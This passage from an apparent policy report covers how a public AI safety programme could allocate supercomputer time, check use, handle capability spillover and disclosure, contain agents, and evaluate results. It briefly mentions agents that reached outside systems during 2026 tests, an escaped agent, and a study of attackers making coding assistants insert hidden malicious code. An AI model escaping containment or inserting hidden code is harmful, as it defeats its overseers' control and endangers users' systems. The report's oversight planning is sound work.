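Strict deadlines can cause smaller rushes. MARCC, an American university computing centre, resets allocations every quarter. It says that groups that have saved their hours try to use them just before the reset, while groups that have run out may have to wait even if the machine is idle. Some experiments are also poorly suited to using their hours at a steady rate. The training experiment's six main runs would take about five weeks on 64 GPUs, followed by months of analysis that needs few GPUs. A funder should let each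 team submit a schedule and take back hours only if the team falls well behind it without explanation.

BriCS's *Resource Management Model* puts giving people quick access to a few GPUs ahead of keeping the whole machine full. This rule is especially good for safety work, because researchers on the interpretability study would otherwise spend much of their time in a queue.

### Whether a safety project can get in

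The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the Isambard-AI grant terms, lists "AI safety research" first among the machine's purposes. But the 2026 open call didn't name safety among its priorities, which were engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. UKRI checked whether each proposal was within the call's remit, and reviewers then scored how well it fitted those priorities.

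Some safety projects could still have qualified. UKRI's description of AI for scientific discovery included new algorithms and software tools, so a team building an interpretability tool could reasonably have argued that it fit. A team testing whether a safeguard stops agents from deleting files would have had to present its work as something else. The wording doesn't show how many safety teams applied or won, but it put them at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their research.

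Gateway's suggested topics are closer to safety research, and include algorithms that resist attack and can explain their decisions. But the award is too small or too short for many of the projects described earlier. It would cover the 10,000 GPU-hours that the interpretability study needs, but would end before the study's 30 weeks were up. A researcher may apply repeatedly, but each application must stand alone. One run of the training experiment, at 8,750 GPU-hours, would fit into one award but would show very little without the other five runs.

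After the open call closed, a university safety group that needed 69,000 hours had no general route to apply through. Competition for the machine is also growing. The government's fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in the first three months of a separate route for start-ups, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The requested time is about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. The government responded by doubling the route's computing time.

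### Reserving time for safety

The simplest remedy is to name AI safety in the next open competition, so that reviewers are allowed to consider it on its merits. They would still have to compare a study of deception with a design for a fusion reactor, and there is no good common scale for that. UKRI could make the comparison easier by creating two safety pools, each with its own budget, and having the applicants in each pool review the other's proposals, provided there are enough applicants to fill both.

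A reserved share gives safety teams more certainty. Isambard-AI has had reserved shares from early on. In April 2024, a slide in *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* listed the AI Safety Institute, the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, which houses the machine, alongside the government's allocation schemes. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* offers a precedent for outside researchers, setting aside up to 6 million GPU-hours over three years for one group of fellows, or 500,000 each. Fellows can revise their requests every year, and hours that one fellow doesn't need can go to another.

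Giving safety research the same amount would take 2 million GPU-hours a year, about 4 per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity. This would cover ten of the training experiments, 50 interpretability studies and 40 agent evaluations on open-weight models, and leave about 530,000 hours. The main danger is that a panel with a fixed share will approve weak projects to use it up. The share should therefore be a minimum that safety projects can exceed in open competition, and unused hours should return to the general pool every quarter.

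Somebody who understands the field has to divide the share of computing time. AISI has experience of this from the Alignment Project, where it first judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A similar panel could allocate computing time. It would work best with its own share of hours, because otherwise it could only recommend projects to officials with other priorities.

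Urgent work needs a separate reserve, because even Gateway takes about a month and BriCS has no power to help sooner. The reserve could follow the model of the American directors' discretionary time, setting aside 200,000 GPU-hours of the safety share and letting one named official award up to 10,000 within two working days. The official should publish each award afterwards, because someone who decides alone can easily favour friends.

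The best arrangement is to reserve a modest share of machine time for safety research, put a safety panel in charge of it, and hold part of it back for emergencies. Safety teams should still be able to apply through the general calls.

### Monthly or yearly decisions

INCITE has one application deadline a year, so a team with a new idea waits six months on average to apply and another seven and a half to start, more than 13 months in total. With monthly deadlines and four weeks of review, the average wait is about six weeks. The difference is large for a field in which the leading model changes several times a year.

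Large projects are harder to judge well in monthly rounds. The open call's budget averages about 670,000 GPU-hours a month, so a single request for 1.4 million would use more than two months' supply. A panel that sees ten proposals at a time also can't know whether a better one will arrive later. Distributed peer review works poorly on this timetable because it needs enough applicants at once to form several pools.

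A safety programme could let an official decide every fortnight on requests of up to 10,000 hours, as Gateway does. Its panel could consider requests of up to 100,000 hours each month, which would include the training experiment, and larger ones twice a year. To keep the monthly decisions fair, the panel should set a standard at the start of the year and carry hours forward when too few proposals meet it.

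### Checking what the hours are for

Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, teams may use Isambard-AI only for the project they described. The university can ask for information to check this and can suspend a team that seems to be breaking the rules. BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids work outside the scope of the award.

Breaches are harder to discover. The portal shows how many hours each member of a project has used, but not what the jobs were for. Inspecting every job would be intrusive and take more staff than any facility has. Gan's point that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research also applies here, since both may involve fine-tuning the same model on the same GPUs.

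An official can first check whether the size of the jobs matches the proposal. The training experiment consists mainly of six runs on 64 GPUs, each lasting less than six days. If the log lists one run on 256 GPUs for ten days, that run has used about 61,000 of the team's 69,000 hours. The official can then tell, without reading any code, that the team is not doing the experiment it proposed. There may be a good reason, so the official should start by asking the team why.

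Teams with larger awards can also send a short quarterly list of their main runs, with the model, purpose and hours for each. An official compares the list with the facility's records and checks a random sample of the runs more closely. Teams should be free to change models or follow up a surprising result as long as they report it, because holding teams to outdated plans would waste more hours than a few teams would misuse.

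### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the use of safety results to make AI systems more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT.

The UK's largest award provides about a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4, so a safety team is very unlikely to train a dangerously strong model from scratch. Spillover is more likely to come from a method, such as a more efficient way to train agents for long tasks, that a company could apply with thousands of times as much computing. Limiting GPU-hours does little to prevent this.

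The existing routes do little to discourage safety research that also advances AI capabilities. UKRI wanted the Innovator route to support projects that would "expand AI capabilities", so a safety team had a reason to advertise any such spillover. A safety programme should instead ask applicants for half a page on how someone could use the results to build a stronger system. The panel can then consider whether a company with no interest in safety would pay for the work. If so, the work would probably happen without public money, which gives the panel a second reason to prefer another project.

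Reviewers will often misjudge whether a safety project will also advance AI capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict how people will use a method in three years. Refusing every project with possible spillover would rule out much of the most useful safety research, including work on making models follow instructions. The panel should refuse a project only when the likely gain in capability is large and the gain in safety is small. In other cases, it can fund the work and agree with the team at the start on which parts to release. The team might, for example, publish its evidence that a safeguard fails but withhold the training code for a stronger agent.

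### Publication

Bristol's terms require Isambard-AI users to share their useful results with the public and forbid research for commercial gain. This is a good default for safety, because a company that helps with a project can't suppress an embarrassing finding. The terms are harder to reconcile with Rapid Access, which is for businesses developing products. The two are compatible only if commercial use begins after the product leaves the machine.

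A safety programme should make the rule stricter by requiring grantees to report every completed test within a year of its end, including tests that found nothing. A team may decide that such a test isn't a useful result, but other teams need to know about it so that they don't repeat it.

The programme also needs an exception for results that would help an attacker. If a team discovers a reliable way around a model's safeguards, it should first tell the company that developed the model, then publish after a fixed period. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days for software flaws, though a company may need longer to retrain a model. The funder should decide on any extension, because a company with a veto could delay publication indefinitely.

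The terms exclude from the machine anything above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security classification, so a team that needs secret information about weapons or attacks has to do that work elsewhere.

### Containing agents

University groups have fewer security staff than the AI companies whose agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026. The Bristol rules deal with such incidents mainly by assigning blame. Users may not undermine the facility's security or break the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against unauthorised access to computers. A team's institution is responsible for everything that happens on its accounts, authorised or not, and must cover third parties' claims against the university. Institutions therefore have a strong reason to be careful, but the rules don't provide doctoral students with a safe place to run agents.

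A facility can do better by basing its requirements on what the agent can do. A model that only returns text needs no special containment. An agent that uses tools should run in the standard sandbox described earlier, with a named person who can stop it. For agents that search for security weaknesses, or whose safeguards the team has removed, the facility should also provide separate servers and require someone to be on duty throughout.

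That last requirement is less expensive than it sounds. At 500 runs at a time, the agent evaluation's 36,000 one-hour runs would take three days. Staffing those days would take nine eight-hour shifts and cost about $6,100 at the salaries used here, which is 5 per cent of the evaluation's computing budget. That cost would be much harder to justify for agents that only sort imitation emails.

### Matching the conditions to the risk

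The staff times in this table are rough estimates.

| Condition | Staff time for the team | Which projects need it |
|---|---|---|
| Check of job sizes | None, because the facility has the records | All |
| Quarterly list of runs | Two days a year | Awards above 10,000 GPU-hours |
| Statement on capability spillover | Half a day | Projects that train models or improve agents |
| Review of results before release | Two days, plus the wait | Projects that may find new attacks or produce dangerous models |
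| Standard sandbox | One day | Agents that use tools |
| Separate servers and staff on duty | Nine shifts for a three-day test | Agents that attack systems or lack safeguards |

Five days of paperwork would cost about $3,400. That is almost a tenth of the value of a $35,000 Gateway award, but only 1.4 per cent of the value of the training experiment's computing. Applying the full set of conditions to everyone would therefore mostly burden small projects. Containment is still worth requiring for every award, because even a small one is enough to run an agent that does damage.

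A researcher who dislikes these conditions can rent 10,000 GPU-hours for the same $35,000 and answer only to the cloud provider. If a public facility's rules are too burdensome, some risky experiments will move to places with less supervision. This is a good reason to keep the paperwork short and provide a sandbox that people want to use, but a much weaker reason to give up oversight. The government is responsible for what happens on its own machine and, unlike most funders, can stop an experiment while it is running.

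BriCS can suspend access during an investigation and end it for serious breaches. A safety programme should end access for teams that hide an incident or mislead the panel. A team that reports an escaped agent within the hour should keep its award and lose a few days of access while staff fix the problem.

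## Dividing a programme's budget and checking the results

The example below shows how a funder could divide $50 million a year among large teams, small projects and shared computing. The figures are an illustration, not a recommendation, and a programme whose applicants were mostly mathematicians would need far less computing.

### A $50 million programme

The programme spends $20 million on five team grants of $4 million each, and $12 million on 30 project grants of $400,000 each. Another $12 million pays for computing, $4 million for engineers shared by all the projects, and $2 million for evaluation and urgent work. At $150,000 per person per year, the rate used in the worked budgets, the programme supports about 240 people: 133 in the teams, 80 in the projects and 27 shared engineers.

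At $3.50 per GPU-hour, $12 million buys 3.4 million hours, enough to run about 390 H100s all year. But some of the money has to go on tokens, because part of the research will test commercial models. If $3 million goes on tokens, it pays for 24 agent evaluations like the one described earlier, and the other $9 million buys 2.6 million GPU-hours.

An official can check the balance by dividing the computing money by the number of staff, which gives $50,000 per person. The interpretability study needed about $45,000 of computing and storage per person-year, the training experiment $83,000 and the agent evaluation $124,000. The budget therefore suits a programme in which most people do interpretability or work that needs less computing. If all 240 staff ran training experiments, GPU time alone would cost about $19 million.

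Half of the last $2 million goes to evaluation. It pays for three people and about 157,000 GPU-hours, enough to repeat one flawed and one clean run of the training experiment nine times. The programme reserves the other half for urgent work, such as testing an important new model.

The table shows how the division might change if the funder's circumstances did.

| Yearly spending | Starting budget | GPU prices halve | A public machine gives 2 million hours | Engineers are hard to hire |
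|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team grants | $20 million | $20 million | $24 million | $16 million |
| Project grants | $12 million | $16 million | $12 million | $16 million |
| Computing | $12 million | $8 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| Shared engineers | $4 million | $4 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Evaluation and urgent work | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

If GPU prices halve, $8 million covers the $3 million for tokens and 2.9 million GPU-hours, which is slightly more GPU time than before. The saving pays for ten more project grants. These are a better use of the money than a sixth team, because the funder can let them end if prices rise again, whereas a team may need five years of support.

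Renting 2 million GPU-hours would cost $7 million, so free time on a public machine leaves enough money for a sixth team and 13 more engineers to help researchers move their code. Funding the sixth team makes sense only if the facility guarantees the hours for the length of the grant. The hours still cost taxpayers $3.7 million at Isambard-AI's $1.86 per useful hour, and an official should include that amount when comparing this programme with one that rents all its computing.

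If engineers won't come for $150,000, the programme can offer 27 posts at $225,000 each, including overheads. In the example, it pays for this by cutting one team and some computing, and it funds ten more small projects that need less engineering. If it still can't fill the posts, the funder should cut computing further rather than pay for GPUs that nobody can use well.

### What to measure

The share of awarded hours that teams use is a good early warning of problems. *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) notes that low use can point to a fault in the service or a mismatch between what the funder bought and what researchers need. High use is much weaker evidence of success, because wasteful code also uses up hours.

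The funder should also record the time from application to the first completed job. The US pilot offers a benchmark (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). It accepts proposals of under three pages at any time, reviews them about once a month, notifies winners within three months and then needs one to three weeks to set them up, so even a slow project should start within about four months. A safety programme should publish the wait for its slowest tenth of projects as well as the median, because a six-month delay for one team barely changes the median.

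The evaluators should repeat a random sample of results to measure how many hold up, and should also repeat any result that a regulator relies on. If they repeated only the surprising ones, the programme would look less reliable than it is. They should keep a separate record of cases where they couldn't get the original models or code, because those cases don't show that a result is wrong. With nine repeats a year, one failure changes the annual success rate by 11 percentage points, so only the combined rate for several years means much.

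Use of the research by developers or regulators is closer to the programme's purpose. A grantee who designed a test can show this use with a document, such as a company's safety report that includes the test, or official guidance that recommends it. Adoption may take years, and some good research will only help indirectly. A company may also choose a weak test because its models pass it, so the evaluators should try each adopted test on models with planted flaws before they count its adoption as a success.

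### Why counts of users and papers mislead

Computing programmes usually report measures of activity. ACCESS, the US system for sharing research computers, lists 58,952 users, 4,542 publications and 9.7 billion processor hours between September 2022 and June 2026. These totals don't show what the research discovered.

User counts are also easy to inflate. In *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) counted 35,185 people who used the machines through "gateways", websites that run calculations for a particular scientific community, and 11,524 who submitted jobs in the ordinary way over the same 16 months. Gateway users were about three quarters of the total but used 3 per cent of the computing. The gateways are useful to biologists. A safety programme that opened a website where students could question a model would also gain thousands of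 users, but it might learn nothing new about safety.

Counting teams has the same weakness. NSF highlights one team that used the national AI resource to study whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and another that used it to train a model to identify crop pests. Each team adds one to the total. Counting papers has this weakness too, since a paper on making agents more capable counts as much as one showing that a popular safeguard fails.

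Satisfaction surveys mainly help a facility find bad service. In an ACCESS survey, 84 per cent of researchers were satisfied with the outcome of their requests for computing time, but a team can be satisfied with hours it doesn't need. Officials should also be wary of "leverage" figures, which compare spending on a facility with the value of the research it supported, because two facilities needed for the same discovery can each claim its full value. Snapp-Childs and colleagues give the example of $200 million spent on XSEDE, the predecessor of ACCESS, which supported research grants worth $4.5 billion.

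### Comparing funded and unfunded teams

Additionality is the hardest thing to measure, because nobody can observe the same team with and without the money. The funder needs a comparison group of similar teams that it turned down. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, since the winners probably had better proposals to begin with.

Drawing lots among near-equal proposals solves this. Suppose the programme chooses ten new projects a year. It funds the best five outright, and if reviewers cannot separate the next ten, it draws five of them at random. After three years it has 15 winners and 15 losers of the draw, chosen only by chance. Two years after each draw, an evaluator who doesn't know which teams won checks whether each team completed the main experiment in its proposal.

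Suppose nine of the 15 winners did so, as did five of the 15 losers, using other money. The success rates are 60 and 33 per cent, so the grants raised the rate by 27 percentage points. About five of the winners' nine successes would have happened anyway, and the grants produced the other four. A report that listed all nine as the programme's achievements would make its effect look more than twice as large as it was.

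With so few teams, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −8 to +61 points, so the grants may have had no effect or a very large one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the funder would need about 51 teams in each group, which would take ten years at this rate.

Several funders could get an answer sooner by agreeing to measure the same outcome and combining their draws. A facility could also get one sooner by following up its draws for computing time, since it makes many more awards than a grant programme. UKRI already allocates some hours on the AI Research Resource by lot, so it would only need to ask unsuccessful applicants what they did next. It should get applicants' agreement when they apply and pay them a little for their time, because those who lose the draw and give up are the least likely to answer.

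Widening the draw would also enlarge the sample, but it could mean funding one proposal while rejecting another that is clearly better. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out this risk when funders draw from every proposal above a quality threshold, as the British Academy and others do. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the foundation's more careful method, which estimates a range for each proposal's rank and includes the proposal in the draw only if that range overlaps the funding line.

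Reviewers' scores near the funding cutoff depend a lot on chance. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study in which 59 per cent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. But Wang's own results support limiting a lottery to proposals near the cutoff. Among 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference rejected, selecting by average score picked out papers that later gained more citations than a lottery's picks would have. These were papers rather than grant proposals, and citations are a poor guide to safety value, but a funder that draws lots among clearly unequal proposals is probably ignoring useful information from its reviewers.

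Even a large and fair funding lottery measures only the effect on borderline projects, so it can't show how much the best ones needed the money. Projects that lose may also use tools that the winners release, which would make the grants look less effective than they are.

### What studies of public computing have found

The best study of computing awards relies on differences that XSEDE's application process created unintentionally. A committee first recommended hours for each project based on its need, without knowing how many were available. Staff then used a formula to cut the recommendations to fit the supply. Two projects with the same need could therefore receive different numbers of hours, depending on how busy the machines were that quarter.

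*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) compared 711 projects in this way, allowing for the size of the recommendation, the scientific field, the starting year and the share of a project's funding from the National Science Foundation, which the formula favoured. Receiving 10 percentage points more of the recommended hours led to about 15 per cent more papers. Researchers with more hours also studied newer and less popular topics. Their work appeared in journals of similar quality but received fewer citations, so a funder that judged the programme by citations would have counted this exploration against it.

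On these figures, cutting every award by 10 points would lose about 13 per cent of the papers, while refusing one average project in ten would lose 10 per cent. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but it mildly supports INCITE's practice of rejecting some projects instead of trimming them all. The study is a working paper, and its most common field is materials research. It covers only projects that produced at least one paper, so it can't show how often a shortage of hours stops a project from publishing anything.

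Boudou and McKeon also explain why machine time may have more additionality than cash. They cite research by Jacob and Lefgren, who found that grants from the National Institutes of Health raised researchers' output only slightly, probably because unsuccessful applicants found other funding. Researchers who need to run a very large simulation have few alternatives to a supercomputer. An AI safety team that needs only eight GPUs can rent them, so small awards of machine time probably make less difference than large ones, unless the team has no money for rental.

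Studies of whole universities are harder to interpret. *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2015) found that local supercomputing made research more efficient in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history, but not in computer science. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), the study compared 212 institutions with and without a machine among the world's 500 fastest. Few historians use supercomputers, so the gains may partly reflect other advantages of the universities that own the machines. A funder can learn little about language models from the computer science finding because it is so old.

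In *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025) looked at computing capacity and staff separately at five American research universities. Across the five, an extra $100,000 a year in salaries for computing staff was associated with 137 more papers. If the salaries caused all of them, each paper would cost only $730, which is not believable. Growing universities hire more computing staff and more scientists at the same time. The study supports paying for people as well as machines, but its figures are not a sound basis for predicting how many papers another engineer would add.

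In a newer study, *Powering Innovation*, Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026) compared changes over time at universities that gained access to high-performance computing with changes at those that didn't, and found a significant improvement in "innovation efficiency". Part of the gain came from attracting leading researchers. If those researchers moved from another university in the same country, the government that paid for the machine gained much less than the university did.

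Other evaluations estimate whether a service is good value for money. Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Use of accounting concepts to study research*, estimated that XSEDE's services would have cost 1.87 to 3.24 times as much on the open market. The lower figure uses cautious prices, such as valuing supercomputing training at the price of a spreadsheet course. This is useful evidence that XSEDE ran its services cheaply, but it doesn't show what researchers would have done without them. Stewart and colleagues write that they generally do not consider that question. John Towns, a co-author, also held the grants that paid for XSEDE.

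Britain hired its evaluators for the AI Research Resource early. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, published the contract in February 2025, before Isambard-AI had fully opened. Starting early lets evaluators record what researchers could do beforehand. A safety programme should also hire evaluators early, and choose its measures before anyone knows which ones will give favourable results.

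### Who uses the national machines

Public computing should help researchers whose universities can't provide it, but most of the users work at the best-equipped universities. White and colleagues found that from 2014 to 2023, universities in the top American category for research activity had 70.8 per cent of the active users of the national resources and accounted for 77.3 per cent of the computing. The average user there used about 40 per cent more computing than the average user elsewhere.

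Those universities also employ a large share of the people who need supercomputers, so this does not prove that selection was unfair. A fair comparison would start with how many eligible researchers each kind of university has. Use is even more concentrated among individuals. About 10 per cent of users consumed roughly 90 per cent of the hours during the first 16 months of ACCESS. That pattern would be normal in a programme that funds a few large training runs.

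A more worrying trend is that the number of users grew steadily over the decade while the number of project leaders running jobs stayed flat. The growth came from existing groups adding students, not from an increase in independent groups with their own questions. ACCESS has since made small requests much simpler and now reports twice as many projects and project leaders as under XSEDE, so application rules probably contributed to the earlier lack of growth in project leaders.

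Allen and Taufer describe how an early advantage can grow. A university with proposal writers, engineers and money to contribute wins more grants, which pay for more of all three. Universities start from unequal positions. Median research spending on computing was $6.1 million at leading research universities in states that qualify for a federal programme to build research capacity, and $14.9 million at those in other states. Concentrating AI safety grants in a few universities also narrows the range of people who decide which risks are worth studying.

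### Signs of failure and what to do about them

The thresholds in this table are starting points that a funder should adjust after its first year.

| Sign of failure | When to act | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unused hours | A team has used less than half of what its own schedule planned by the midpoint | Ask why, send an engineer if the code is the problem, and reassign hours the team no longer needs |
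| Staff without hours | No job has run eight weeks after salaries began | Give hours from the reserve, and approve staff and computing together next time |
| Repeated winners | More than half of new awards go to groups that already hold one | Set aside small awards for new groups and help them with engineering |
| Drift towards capabilities | Unplanned runs mainly make models stronger | Agree a new plan or stop further hours |

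If teams in the example left a fifth of their 2.6 million rented GPU-hours unused, the programme would waste $1.8 million a year, enough to employ 12 people. The programme also wastes money when it pays staff who are waiting for GPU-hours, though this loss doesn't appear in a facility's records. Employing five people for four months while they wait for a machine costs $250,000, more than the GPU time for the whole training experiment.

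Groups that win repeatedly are harder to judge, because they may be doing the best work. The funder can compare how often the results of old and new grantees can be replicated. If the new groups do as well, the panel has probably been giving too much weight to reputation. If they do worse, the funder may need to give them better engineering support before concluding that their ideas are weaker.

Drift often happens in small, reasonable steps. A team that tests agents may improve them to make the tests realistic, then find that the improvements are easier to publish than the tests. Checking the list of runs will catch some of this, but evaluators should also look at who uses the results. If companies adopt the programme's training methods and ignore its safety tests, the funder should change what it asks for in the next call, even if every team kept to its plan.
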